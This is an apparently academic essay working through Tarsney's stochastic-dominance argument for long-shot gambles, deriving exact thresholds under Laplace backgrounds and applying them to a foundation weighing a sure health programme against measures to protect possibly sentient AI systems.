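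The threshold for dominance avoids this problem. Tarsney points out that it applies to sets of outcomes, because dominance depends on the total chance of reaching a level of value. The threshold also depends on the choice and the background uncertainty, so no probability is too small in itself. It is a thousand times lower against a sure gain of 0.01 LE than against a sure gain of 10 LE, and a wider background distribution lowers it further.

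The threshold rules out less than a cut-off would. Someone whose p is below it may decline the long shot or take it. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to give up ten certain lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance will need another principle to support that view.

### Exact thresholds for a Laplace background

For one family of backgrounds, we can replace the rule of thumb with exact figures. We derived the formulas below using the method of the Basic Gamble, and they are not Tarsney's results.

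Take any level x. If the background already reaches x, both options reach it too, so only shortfalls matter. S makes up a shortfall of at most s. L makes up a shortfall of at most a, provided it succeeds. L is therefore at least as likely as S to reach x if p is at least

r(x) = Pr / Pr.

The ratio r(x) is the probability in a narrow strip divided by the probability in a wide strip, where both strips end at x. L dominates S if p is at least r(x) at every level x, and S dominates L if p is at most r(x) at every level x. So we need the largest and smallest values of r.

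Suppose x lies to the left of the centre. As we move further left from x, a Laplace density falls by a factor of e^(−t/ρ) over a distance t. The narrow strip then holds a share 1 − e^(−s/ρ) of all the probability below x, and the wide strip holds a share 1 − e^(−a/ρ). The ratio is the same at every such level. It is also the largest possible, because a Laplace density never falls faster than this as we move left, and a faster fall would be the only way to pack more of the wide strip's probability into the narrow strip next to x. This gives the requirement threshold:

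L dominates S if p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ)).

Now suppose x lies to the right of the centre by a or more. Moving left from x, the density rises by a factor of e^(t/ρ), which is as fast as it can rise. The narrow strip gets as small a share as it ever does, and r reaches its minimum. This gives the exclusion threshold:

S dominates L if p ≤ (e^(s/ρ) − 1) / (e^(a/ρ) − 1).

Between the two thresholds, neither option dominates, because L's chance of success is too small to match S at low levels of total value but large enough to beat S at high ones.

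A result in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) serves as a check. It concerns a person deciding whether to accept a single gamble X. The gamble's riskiness is the number R that solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1, an index due to Aumann and Serrano. The background's "exponential size" is the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which its density rises. For a Laplace distribution, the exponential size is ρ. If X has a positive expected value, accepting it stochastically dominates rejecting it when R is no greater than the background's exponential size.

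Switching from S to L amounts to accepting a gamble that gains a − s with probability p and loses s otherwise. Setting its riskiness equal to ρ gives

(1 − p) × e^(s/ρ) + p × e^(−(a − s)/ρ) = 1,

and solving for p yields the requirement threshold. Treating the switch from L to S in the same way, with the background reflected left to right, yields the exclusion threshold.

Mu and colleagues consider much smaller bets. A fifty-fifty chance of winning $550 or losing $500 becomes dominant under a Laplace background with a standard deviation of $7,785. They cite a survey of clients of a US bank, with a median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 per cent rejected that bet. The bet was hypothetical, so the survey is weak evidence of how the clients would act with real money. But it suggests that people often face background uncertainty well above this threshold and still decline the bet. Mu and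 colleagues conclude that theories of choice cannot explain this without "narrow framing", meaning that people judge a bet separately from the other uncertainty about their wealth.

### Why a larger prize soon stops helping

When s is small compared with ρ, the requirement threshold is close to (s/ρ) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ)). This is at least as large as both s/a and s/ρ, and no larger than their sum. L has a higher expected value than S when the probability is above s/a. An advocate can make s/a as small as she likes by describing a bigger prize, but that does not change s/ρ, which depends on what the sure thing is worth and how unsure the agent is about the rest of the world.

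The foundation's original choice was between one life for certain and a one-in-5-million chance of 10 million LE. The Sufficiency Theorem guarantees that L dominates if the background's IQR is at least 20 million LE. The exact formula lowers that threshold to about 8.7 million. Even if the prize were infinite, the IQR would have to be at least 6.9 million, so below that width the foundation may fund the health programme however many machines there might be.

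For very large prizes, the exact requirement threshold is 1.39 × s/IQR under a Laplace background and about 1.45 × s/IQR under a Cauchy background. Tarsney's rule of thumb therefore sets the threshold a little too low, and in his own example the exact Laplace figure is 1.4 × 10^-8. The Necessity Theorem's floor is half of that, because it is calculated as if L added the full probability p of reaching every level. At the centre of the background, the total would reach the level half the time without the prize, so even an infinite prize adds only half of p.

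The table below gives both thresholds for s = 10 LE and a = 10^9 LE. L has the higher expected value when p is above 10^-8.

| Scale of the background, ρ (LE) | S dominates if p is at most | L dominates if p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | practically 0 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| 10^7 | practically 0 (4 × 10^-50) | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10^9 | 5.8 × 10^-9 | 1.6 × 10^-8 |
| 10^10 | 9.5 × 10^-9 | 1.05 × 10^-8 |
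| 10^12 | 9.995 × 10^-9 | 1.0005 × 10^-8 |

In the top row the agent's uncertainty is small compared with the prize. She can decline a gamble with ten thousand times the expected value of the sure thing or accept almost any gamble, however poor. In the bottom row she has practically no room to do either.

The ratio of the requirement threshold to the exclusion threshold is exactly e^((a − s)/ρ), so the gap depends almost entirely on the size of the prize relative to the scale of the background. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 2 when the background's IQR is about twice the prize, and are within 10 per cent of each other when it is about 15 times the prize. Nobody could estimate to within 10 per cent the chance that a measure helps sentient machines. With a background that wide, two people who disagree about funding the measure almost certainly disagree about p or a, and their attitudes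 to risk matter very little.

Other background distributions behave the same way if both tails are thick enough. Tarsney's argument about stretching implies this, and Mu and colleagues prove it for gambles with bounded payoffs.

### What a wider background requires

Suppose the AI measure has a one-in-10-million chance of producing 10^9 LE, which gives it an expected value of 100 LE, compared with 10 LE for the health programme. If ρ is 10^7, the measure is optional, because it would need a one-in-a-million chance of success to be required. If ρ is 10^9, the foundation must fund it. The only difference is that in the second case the foundation is less sure how much welfare there is elsewhere.

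Background uncertainty can also favor the mugger in Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging. Assuming the story's odds and reward, a happy life of 80 years and a Laplace background, Pascal may keep his wallet if the background's IQR is below about 470 billion LE. Above that, handing it over stochastically dominates keeping it.

Tarsney stresses that the threshold protects someone guided by dominance alone even if her credence shrinks more slowly than the promises grow. Once her credence falls below the threshold, no further promise can oblige her to pay. But how much the threshold protects her depends on the width of the background. If the IQR is a trillion LE, the threshold for so small a sacrifice is lower than the initial credence Bostrom gave Pascal.

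Tarsney admits that the main worry about his view is that it requires too much, including taking gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of any benefit. He replies that the arguments for obeying dominance are far stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles. If one turns out to be dominant, he thinks we have discovered an unexpectedly good argument for taking it.

The reply works well against someone who accepts his whole setup and merely dislikes the result, but less well against someone who doubts the setup. The case for dominance rests on simple examples such as the coin tickets, where we can see all the payoffs. The verdict about the AI measure also requires a claim about the shape of an enormous distribution, the assumption that the background is independent of the gamble, and a decision to rank whole worlds. Someone who finds the verdict incredible can keep dominance and reject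 one of these three requirements.

### What a wider background rules out

The exclusion threshold gets less attention, but it matters to anyone who supports AI welfare measures on precautionary grounds. Suppose the chance of success is 5 × 10^-9 and the prize is still 10^9 LE. The measure has an expected value of 5 LE, half that of the health programme. Funding it is still permissible for the foundation if ρ is 10^7. But if ρ is 10^9, the chance of success is below the exclusion threshold of 5.8 × 10^-9, so the health programme dominates and funding the measure is impermissible.

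Caution is the usual reason for protecting machines that might be sentient, and a cautious person may prefer to fund the measure even when its expected value is lower than the health programme's, because the measure can act as insurance against a harm. Suppose that with probability p the world will contain a billion LE of machine suffering unless the foundation funds the measure. If it funds the health programme instead, it gains 10 LE and the risk remains. If it funds the measure, it removes the risk but gains nothing else. Choosing the measure is then like buying insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. If the measure were instead a long shot at a benefit, only people who like risk would prefer it to a sure thing with a higher expected value.

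This version mirrors the original choice and a Laplace distribution is symmetric, so the same two ratios decide which option dominates, and both thresholds are unchanged. When ρ is 10^7, caution is enough to justify the measure. A loss of a billion LE is a hundred times the scale of the background, so failing to prevent the suffering would make totals that are otherwise almost impossible much more likely.

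The defence fails when ρ is 10^9. A cautious person worries most about total values more than a billion LE below the centre. For any level in that range, ten extra lives lower the chance of ending up below it by a proportion of 10 in a billion, while the unprevented risk of machine suffering raises that chance by about 8.6 in a billion. The health programme therefore makes even the worst totals less likely, and someone who cares only about avoiding terrible worlds should fund it.

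## How wide the uncertainty about the universe's welfare is, and what its tails look like

Someone who accepts dominance and ranks whole worlds still has to work out how uncertain she should be about total welfare. The width of her uncertainty sets the requirement threshold, and its tails determine whether there is a threshold at all. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value of the world should have wide, large-tailed uncertainty about it. The only figure he commits to for the width is an IQR of at least about 10^9 LE, and he thinks the true figure may be very much larger. With a Laplace background whose IQR is 10^9 LE and a very large prize, the foundation has to give up one certain life for the AI measure once p reaches about 1.4 × 10^-9.

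### Lives on Earth

Part of the uncertainty is about the past. Tarsney cites estimates that about 10^11 humans have ever lived, and that at least 10^11 mammals and 10^13 vertebrates are alive now, which suggests historical totals above 10^18 mammals and 10^21 vertebrates. Estimates of today's animal populations already differ by orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether insects have welfare. We know even less about average welfare, including whether it has been positive.

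Total welfare is the number of lives multiplied by their average value, so when there are many lives, a little uncertainty about the average makes the total very uncertain. If the foundation is uncertain about the average value of past human lives by only 0.01 LE, it is uncertain about their total value by 10^9 LE. An uncertainty of 0.5 LE, which seems modest given how little we know about most of those people, gives 5 × 10^10 LE. For someone who also counts fish and birds, an uncertainty of a millionth of an LE about the average vertebrate gives 10^15 LE. Tarsney's figure therefore looks conservative for anyone who adds up welfare across history.

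He also points to future choices as a source of uncertainty. If people will face n independent choices like the present one, uncertainty about their combined outcome grows with the square root of n. A trillion choices, each with a standard deviation of 1 LE, have a combined standard deviation of only a million LE. Tarsney notes that such a series also cannot produce large tails on its own if each choice has limited stakes.

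The argument does not require pure utilitarianism. Tarsney considers someone who also cares about keeping promises, being a good friend and her own projects. If these considerations simply add to the value of her options, her uncertainty about the rest of the world is as wide as before, and only a very extreme view would give an ordinary promise a weight close to 10^9 LE. On views that give distant welfare no weight, the background uncertainty is much narrower.

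### Other civilizations

Tarsney's other main source of wide uncertainty about the universe's welfare is life elsewhere, for which he cites *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paper is about the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and the number of years a civilization remains detectable. Published estimates of the number of civilizations range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

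Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how relying on single best guesses hides uncertainty. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor at 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilizations on average. The probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10^-44. If we instead let the factors vary over their ranges, that probability rises to 21 per cent.

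They then apply the idea to the literature by repeatedly drawing one published estimate for each factor at random and multiplying the draws. The resulting distribution for the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy has a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. It gives a 30 per cent chance that the number is below 1, and a 10 per cent chance that it is below 10^-10, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe.

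These figures put the lower quartile below 1 civilization and the upper quartile at 100 or more, so the interquartile range (IQR) is at least 99 civilizations. If each civilization had Earth's present population of about 8 billion, with lives worth 1 LE each, the IQR would be at least about 8 × 10^11 LE for one galaxy at one moment, or 800 times Tarsney's minimum.

That calculation overstates the case for a wide distribution, though, because it pools guesses and doesn't yet account for our having detected no other civilizations. When Sandberg and colleagues account for this, they find a substantial probability that we are alone. Their review of the science also makes the factor for the origin of life uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude, far more than the literature had allowed. But most of that range is very close to zero, and whether the chance of life on a suitable planet is 10^-50 or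 10^-150 makes almost no difference to the number of lives we should expect to find. So the research that shows how uncertain we are also gives us reason to put a good deal of probability on there being no other civilizations.

### Why a small chance of a vast population barely lowers the threshold

Suppose the foundation gives 90 per cent probability to a universe in which only Earth's welfare is uncertain, with a Laplace distribution of scale 10^9 LE, and 10 per cent to a universe with many civilizations, with a scale of 10^15 LE and the same centre. The standard deviation of the mixture is more than 300,000 times that of the Earth-only background. But if the sure thing is worth 10 LE and the prize is enormous, the requirement threshold falls only from 1.0 × 10^-8 to 0.9 × 10^-8.

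To see why, recall that the long shot has to make up for the probability that the background falls short of some level by no more than s. At the centre, the Earth-only hypothesis contributes nearly all of that probability. Spreading the remaining 10 per cent more thinly can remove at most a tenth of it. As a rough rule, with c for the probability of the narrow hypothesis and ρ for its scale,

threshold ≈ c × s / ρ.

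A chance that the universe is teeming with life therefore helps the AI measure much less than one might think. The benefit depends on how little probability the foundation gives to any hypothesis on which total welfare is fairly well known. If we took the resampled literature at face value, and the observable universe were all there is, the 10 per cent chance that we are alone would keep other civilizations from lowering the Earth-only threshold by much more than a factor of ten.

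The same holds for animals. Someone certain that fish matter has an enormously wide background uncertainty, but someone who gives a one-half probability to the view that only humans matter, and treats moral doubt like any other doubt, has a threshold about half as high as the human-only one. So the threshold depends mostly on uncertainty about human lives on Earth, the least exotic source on Tarsney's list.

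### Tarsney's arguments for large tails

Tarsney gives three arguments that the background has large tails. One is based on the limits of what we can know. If the tails were thinner than exponential, then far enough out we would have to regard one total as vastly more probable than another one unit away. For example, he says our evidence doesn't favour either of two adjacent totals near minus 19 trillion that strongly.

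Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10^9 LE, the two adjacent totals in Tarsney's example differ in probability by only about 0.002 per cent. The difference between adjacent totals reaches a factor of two at around minus 7 × 10^17 LE. Tarsney is right that a normal distribution eventually assigns absurdly different probabilities to adjacent totals, but this happens much further out than his example suggests.

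Another argument starts from the size of the universe, for which nobody has established an upper limit. Tarsney uses a starting assumption from cosmology, the astronomer's prior, which supposes that the universe is finite and that every value of a curvature parameter between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Values nearer 0 mean a larger universe. The chance that the volume exceeds v then falls in proportion to v^(-2/3), far more slowly than an exponential tail would. The probability that the universe is at least a thousand times the minimum volume is 1 per cent, and the probability that it is at least a million times the minimum is 0.01 per cent.

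Observations rule out small universes. Tarsney cites an estimate, with 99 per cent confidence, that the whole universe is at least about 7.7 times the size of the observable part. But measurements cannot determine the curvature more finely than about one part in 10,000, so they cannot distinguish a very large finite universe from an even larger one, and the far tail of the distribution remains. To get from volume to welfare, Tarsney also needs to assume that larger universes are not much emptier, and that average welfare could be either positive or negative, an assumption he calls unassailable.

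The second assumption is the important one for the AI measure, because whether L dominates S depends on the lower tail of the background distribution. L can dominate only if there is a real chance that the universe is enormously worse than we think. A heavy upper tail, in which there are enormous happy populations, does not help.

Tarsney also argues that any credence above zero in a distribution with exponential or heavier tails is enough to give the foundation's overall distribution exponential or heavier tails. If the foundation is unsure which distribution is right, its overall distribution is an average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Far enough out, the candidate with the heaviest tails contributes almost all of the probability in that average.

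### Heavier tails than Laplace

Once the tails are exponential, making them heavier changes the thresholds little. Tarsney's two gambles had higher thresholds with a Cauchy background than with a Laplace one mostly because that Cauchy distribution had a narrower middle. With the same IQR, the Laplace thresholds are 0.2567 and 0.0089, close to the Cauchy's 0.2597 and 0.0095. For practical purposes, the foundation can ignore the difference between the two shapes and consider only the IQR.

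### A normal background

If the background is normally distributed, its tails are too thin for the long shot L ever to strictly dominate the sure thing S. Far enough into the left tail, nearly all of the probability below any given level lies within s of that level. S therefore raises nearly all of those outcomes to at least that level, while L does so only with probability p.

The level below which S does better than L depends on the numbers. Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 10^9 LE, S is worth a sure 10 LE, and L gives a prize of 10^9 LE with probability p = 10^-7, so that L has ten times the expected value of S. Then, for every level down to about 9.9 standard deviations below the mean, total welfare is more likely to reach that level with L than with S. The probability that the background is lower than that is about 2 × 10^-23. L's greatest advantage in the probability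 of reaching any level is 3.5 × 10^-8, while S's is about 7.5 × 10^-33.

Only people with a strange attitude to risk can decline L on these grounds. The agent with utility −e^(−tx), from the discussion of Pomatto and colleagues, prefers S here only if t is above 10^-8 per LE. At that threshold, saving one life matters about 10^43 times as much to her in a world ten standard deviations below the mean as in an average world.

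One might still apply the principle literally. This agent prefers more value to less, so if she may choose S, then S is not irrational, even if she is an unusual agent.

But the reply assumes that the background is exactly normal, even at ten standard deviations, and no evidence could show that. At the level where L begins to fail, the normal distribution makes adjacent one-unit intervals differ in probability by about one part in 100 million. A Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^9 makes them differ by one part in a billion. Nobody has intuitions fine enough to choose between these. If the foundation gives even a little credence to the Laplace distribution, and averages, it gets a threshold again:

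| Credence in the Laplace background (the rest on the normal) | L dominates if p is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in a million | 5.4 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in 10^20 | just under 10^-7 |
| 0 | never |

To decline L at p = 10^-7 because the tails are thin, the foundation would have to be more certain that they are thin than anyone can be of anything about the universe. The table also shows that the strict conclusion now depends on a credence of one in 10^20, which is uncomfortable for an argument that began as a way of resisting tiny probabilities. But the strict conclusion probably matters less than it seems to, because with either shape of tail, L is more likely than S to reach every level that a person could have a practical reason to care about.

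The normal background is of no use to someone who views the measure as insurance against machine suffering. In this mirror-image case, the measure fails to dominate the health programme only because it is slightly less likely to reach extremely good totals, and a cautious person would not decline insurance for that reason.

### A floor under total welfare

A floor on total welfare also rules out strict dominance, since only S guarantees a total of at least the floor plus s. How much this matters depends on where the floor is. If we cut off a Laplace background of scale 10^9 at 100 billion LE below its centre and keep the other numbers, S is more likely to reach a given total only if that total is within about 105 million LE of the floor. The probability that the background falls in that region is about 2 × 10^-45, so the objection is no more serious than the one from the normal distribution.

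A floor on total welfare can matter when it is close to the likely totals. Consider an optimist who is certain that lives everywhere are good on the whole, so total welfare cannot be negative. Suppose her probability density for background welfare is highest at zero and falls exponentially from there, with a scale of 10^9 LE. With the same s, a and p, S is now more likely than the AI measure to reach any given level below about 95 million LE, and she gives a 9 per cent probability to a total in that range. She can decline the AI measure for the ordinary reason that she wants to ensure ten more happy lives in a rather empty universe.

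Tarsney would say that she is not entitled to her certainty. He is inclined to assign zero probability only to what is impossible a priori and perhaps to what observation has directly contradicted. On that view nobody's background has a floor, not even that of someone who cares only about her own village. He admits that the view is controversial and does not defend it, but he hardly needs it here. Anyone who has looked at the lives of wild animals can see that average welfare might be negative, and an ordinary credence in that possibility is enough to rule out a floor at zero.

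### When the future has no expected value

Heavy tails make stochastic dominance easier to establish but can leave expected value undefined. The astronomer's prior gives the volume of the universe an infinite mean, so if average welfare might be positive or negative, the expected total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence about the future leads to the same conclusion. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in its lives, and that we should maximize expected value. He considers the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. A game that takes n tosses has a payoff of size 2^n/n, which is positive when n is odd and negative when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 −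 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which can add up to any number depending on the order of the terms, so the game has no expected value.

Any real chance of such a game leaves a prospect without an expected value, whatever else the prospect contains. Wilkinson puts little weight on the possibility that someone will play it, because a person might reasonably give that zero probability. His main argument models life beyond the point where we can predict anything specific. In the model, life spreads into clusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another. The expected number of clusters therefore never shrinks, so the expected total of cluster-years over endless time is infinite. If an average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad,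 the expected value of the future is again infinity minus infinity.

Wilkinson admits that the even chance is unrealistic and that endless growth may be physically impossible, but he replies that we do not know endless growth to be impossible. Any probability above zero is enough, so the argument is hard to resist for anyone who won't rule the model out completely. The absurd consequence is that an expected value maximizer cannot say that any available option is better than any other, or even that an option is as good as itself.

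Stochastic dominance can rank options even when their expected values are undefined. Tarsney compares the Pasadena game with the Altadena game, which pays one unit more in every case. Neither has an expected value, but Altadena dominates. Comparing L and S is less simple, but the strip calculations use only the probabilities of particular intervals, so they work even for a Cauchy background, which has no mean. The foundation can therefore know that L gives a better chance than S of reaching any given total, even if it cannot state the expected value of the world.

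*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) uses stochastic dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The post calls it absurd to claim, as Tarsney does, that one option is rationally better than another only when it dominates. One can accept the backup role without settling that dispute. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory. He argues that many existing extensions cannot compare the options people actually face, and proposes a stronger one that he thinks can.

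The simple model assumes that the AI measure produces a fixed benefit if it succeeds. If success instead had long-run consequences that could be wonderful or terrible, with tails on both sides at least as heavy as those of the background, the measure would make both extremely good and extremely bad totals more likely. Neither option would then dominate, and no increase in p short of certainty would change that. Showing that the AI measure dominates therefore requires some confidence that it would not do immense harm, as well as a chance that it would do immense good.

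### An infinite universe

Tarsney regards the possibility that the universe is infinite as the most serious objection to his argument for large tails. If the universe contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, there is no total welfare for the foundation to be unsure about, and a thousand extra happy lives would not increase the number of good ones.

Tarsney offers a partial repair. Suppose the world has a 45 per cent chance of having infinite positive value, a 45 per cent chance of having infinite negative value and a 10 per cent chance of having finite value, and the foundation cannot change these chances. The infinite cases then add the same amount to both options' chances of reaching any finite level, so the difference between those chances is a tenth of what it would be if the world were certainly finite. Its sign at each level is unchanged, so the requirement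 threshold does not change either, though p now stands for the chance of success in a finite world. He extends this to worlds that contain infinite amounts of both good and bad by treating them as having a special value that cannot be compared with any finite one.

The repair works however small the chance that the world is finite. Some people will find that hard to accept, since the foundation's whole decision could depend on a cosmological hypothesis it believes is almost certainly false. If the foundation is certain that the world is infinite, S and L have exactly the same prospect on this way of measuring value, so it has no reason to choose one over the other.

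To do better we need a way of ranking infinite worlds. Tarsney assumes that one exists, and points out that dominance needs only a ranking, while expected value needs amounts of value. But not every ranking preserves his result. Suppose we can compare two infinite worlds only when they differ in finitely many lives. Consider the world in which the health programme succeeds against a particular background. The only worlds at least as good as that one have nearly the same background. Given that background, L produces such a world only if it succeeds. A good outcome against one background can no longer make up for a bad outcome against another, so L does not dominate, however wide the foundation's uncertainty is.

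An infinite prize causes less trouble than an infinite background. Tarsney calculates that if someone's background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000, she must give up any sure gain of up to slightly more than 10 units for a 1 per cent chance of infinite value. If the sure gain is larger, she may refuse the gamble.

### Imprecise probabilities

Tarsney assumes that agents can assign an exact probability to everything relevant. Few people could do that for the sentience of a machine, let alone the welfare of the universe. Some philosophers think that a person with such poor evidence should have a set of probability distributions that her evidence allows, and should regard an option as required only if every distribution in the set supports it.

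On this view, L must dominate S on every admissible distribution. Suppose again that the sure thing is 10 LE and the prize is 10^9 LE, and that the foundation allows any Laplace background with a scale between 10^9 and 10^12 LE. The foundation is then required to fund the AI measure only if its lowest admissible value of p is at least 1.6 × 10^-8, the exact threshold for the narrowest background. It is required to fund the health programme only if its highest admissible p is at most 5.8 × 10^-9. If its values of p run from 10^-9 to 10^-6, it may choose either. A commenter on *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems*, a forum post about Tarsney's paper, makes the related point that someone in deep uncertainty may not know which option has the higher expected value.

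An agent who averages her candidate distributions ends up with the heaviest tails among them, which is why a one-in-10^20 credence in the Laplace distribution was enough to restore a threshold. If her uncertainty is imprecise and she keeps the candidates separate, the thinnest tails determine whether L dominates. With even one normal distribution in her set, L does not dominate on that distribution for any p below 1, so she is never strictly required to choose it. Tarsney's argument from averaging therefore does not apply to her. She could reasonably ignore failures of dominance that occur only ten standard deviations below the mean, but that would be a further principle, weaker than dominance and without its proof.

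Whether she must fund the measure would still depend on the lowest admissible p. Reasonable people disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely a given AI system is to be sentient, and perhaps by more about how likely one grant is to help it. If she takes that whole range seriously, raising the highest estimate, or even the middle one, would not change whether she must fund it. An advocate would have to persuade her that the lowest estimates are unreasonable.

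## Measures to protect AI systems, tested against the thresholds

Since 2025 researchers have published several estimates of q, the probability that the AI systems concerned are sentient, but almost nothing on d, the probability that a measure makes the difference if they are. Their views about the size of the payoff, a, imply values more than fifty orders of magnitude apart.

### How likely the systems are to be sentient

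Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The welfare condition brings this definition close to digital sentience, but excludes systems with much less to gain or lose than a person.

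| Digital minds exist by | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |

The median participant gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that somebody will eventually create one.

These figures give the probability that at least one such system will exist somewhere. The foundation needs q, the probability that the particular systems it could help are sentient, which may be much lower. Caviola and Saad also warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. For 2040, the median was about 50 per cent among the digital minds researchers and among the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters, though there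 were only seven forecasters.

Two recent models cover systems that already exist. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a model of itself. Experts judged how likely the large language models of 2024 were to have each indicator. The evidence lowers the probability that these language models are conscious from one in six to a median of 0.08. Individual perspectives give probabilities from 0.02 to 0.57.

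Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the figure of 0.08, because it depends heavily on a starting probability they chose for illustration. They put more trust in the likelihood ratio of 0.43, which means the evidence is a little less than half as probable if the models are conscious as it is if they are not. The ratio is 4.6 for chickens and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Someone who began with a 50 per cent probability that language models are conscious would end at about 30 per cent, and someone who began at 1 per cent would end at about 0.4 per cent.

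Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour down to the way an organism interacts with its environment. Their assessments of current language models run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They stress that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an empirical range. The result depends as much on which level one considers critical as on how one reads the evidence.

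*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 3.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. Those systems are now very old, and the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

Both models are about consciousness, but a conscious system might feel nothing good or bad. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad treats this possibility as remote. He knows of no remotely plausible hypothesis on which AI systems could have experiences but could not have good or bad ones. His claim concerns what is possible, so it only weakly supports treating the probability that today's models are conscious as equal to the probability that they have good or bad experiences. A person could still reasonably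 defend a q of one in a hundred or one in two for present systems.

### Nobody has estimated the chance of making a difference

Nobody seems to have published a numerical estimate of d for any measure to protect AI systems. The closest is a qualitative discussion by Birnbaum (2026) in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*. He went to a conference on AI consciousness and welfare inclined to think digital minds might be a top priority, and left thinking that the stakes could be enormous but that "our current levers may be weaker" than he had supposed. He does not attempt a full calculation, which he thinks would be fairly uninformative at this stage.

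Other causes do have such figures. Birnbaum cites a 2019 estimate by Saulius Simcikas of the research organisation Rethink Priorities that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns affects between 9 and 120 years of chicken life. A comparable figure for AI would require knowing which changes improve a system's experience, and there is no reliable way to tell. Asking the system is not enough, since developers can train it to give a particular answer.

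The main uncertainty about d for long-run measures is whether early work has lasting effects. Birnbaum cites Andreas Mogensen's argument that factory farming may persist largely because it became entrenched before anyone reflected on it seriously. Early habits in how people treat AI could become entrenched in the same way, so a small effort now might matter for a very long time. But public attitudes may change completely once AI disrupts people's jobs, and moral concern often collapses when it requires sacrifice. More advanced AI may also do the research faster and better. If so, the same insights would arrive without the foundation's money, and d would be close to zero even if the research succeeded.

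The field is small, with probably fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding in the low millions. Other things being equal, this should raise d for a single grant, but it gives no basis for choosing between a starting value of one in ten and one in a billion.

### From a training run to the affectable universe

If 80 years of happy life count as 1 LE, we can convert some published figures into values of a. Saad cites an estimate that the largest training run known when he wrote used about as much computation as 10,000 years of human experience, which is only 125 LE. A measure that changed all of a system's experience in such a run from neutral to happy would need an 8 per cent chance of success to match saving ten lives for certain.

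Deployment could involve far more. Caviola and Saad asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would then take to collectively match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. Some participants expected much slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was nearly 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

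Welfare capacity limits how much welfare a measure could change at any one time. A billion digital minds with human capacities would have about 12.5 million LE at stake each year, so a measure that improved their welfare by one per cent of that amount would be worth 125,000 LE a year.

For the long run, Saad quotes calculations by Toby Newberry that the solar system could support 10^30 digital persons, the Milky Way 10^45 and the affectable universe 10^54. The calculations assume that digital persons use energy as efficiently as human brains and that 1 per cent of the starlight is available to run them. Saad calls the figures highly speculative and does not predict that such populations will exist or say that it would be good if they did.

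### Three cases

Suppose again that the health programme saves ten lives for certain, so s is 10 LE, and that the background has a Laplace distribution. All the inputs for the AI measures below are illustrative.

The near-term measure changes how a developer treats systems that exist now. The foundation puts q at 0.05. It estimates a 20% chance that its grant leads to the change and a 50% chance that the change then improves the systems' experience, so d is 0.1 and p is 0.005. The prize is 10,000 LE, which would be right if the measure spared a million systems with human capacities about ten months of suffering each, and if a month of this suffering were as bad as a month of happy life is good.

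The long-run policy is meant to influence how our descendants treat digital minds. Here q is 0.5, d is 2 × 10^-9 and p is 10^-9. The prize is 10^20 LE, which is a ten-billionth of what Newberry's figures allow for the solar system alone.

The third case is closer to a Pascal's mugging. Someone tells the foundation that a particular grant will decide the fate of digital minds worth 10^60 LE, and the foundation gives the claim a probability of 10^-30.

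| | Near-term measure | Long-run policy | Mugger's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.005 | 10^-9 | 10^-30 |
| a (LE) | 10^4 | 10^20 | 10^60 |
| Expected value (LE) | 50 | 10^11 | 10^30 |
| Verdict if ρ is 10^5 LE | Must fund | Optional | Optional |
| Verdict if ρ is 10^9 LE | Must fund | Optional | Optional |
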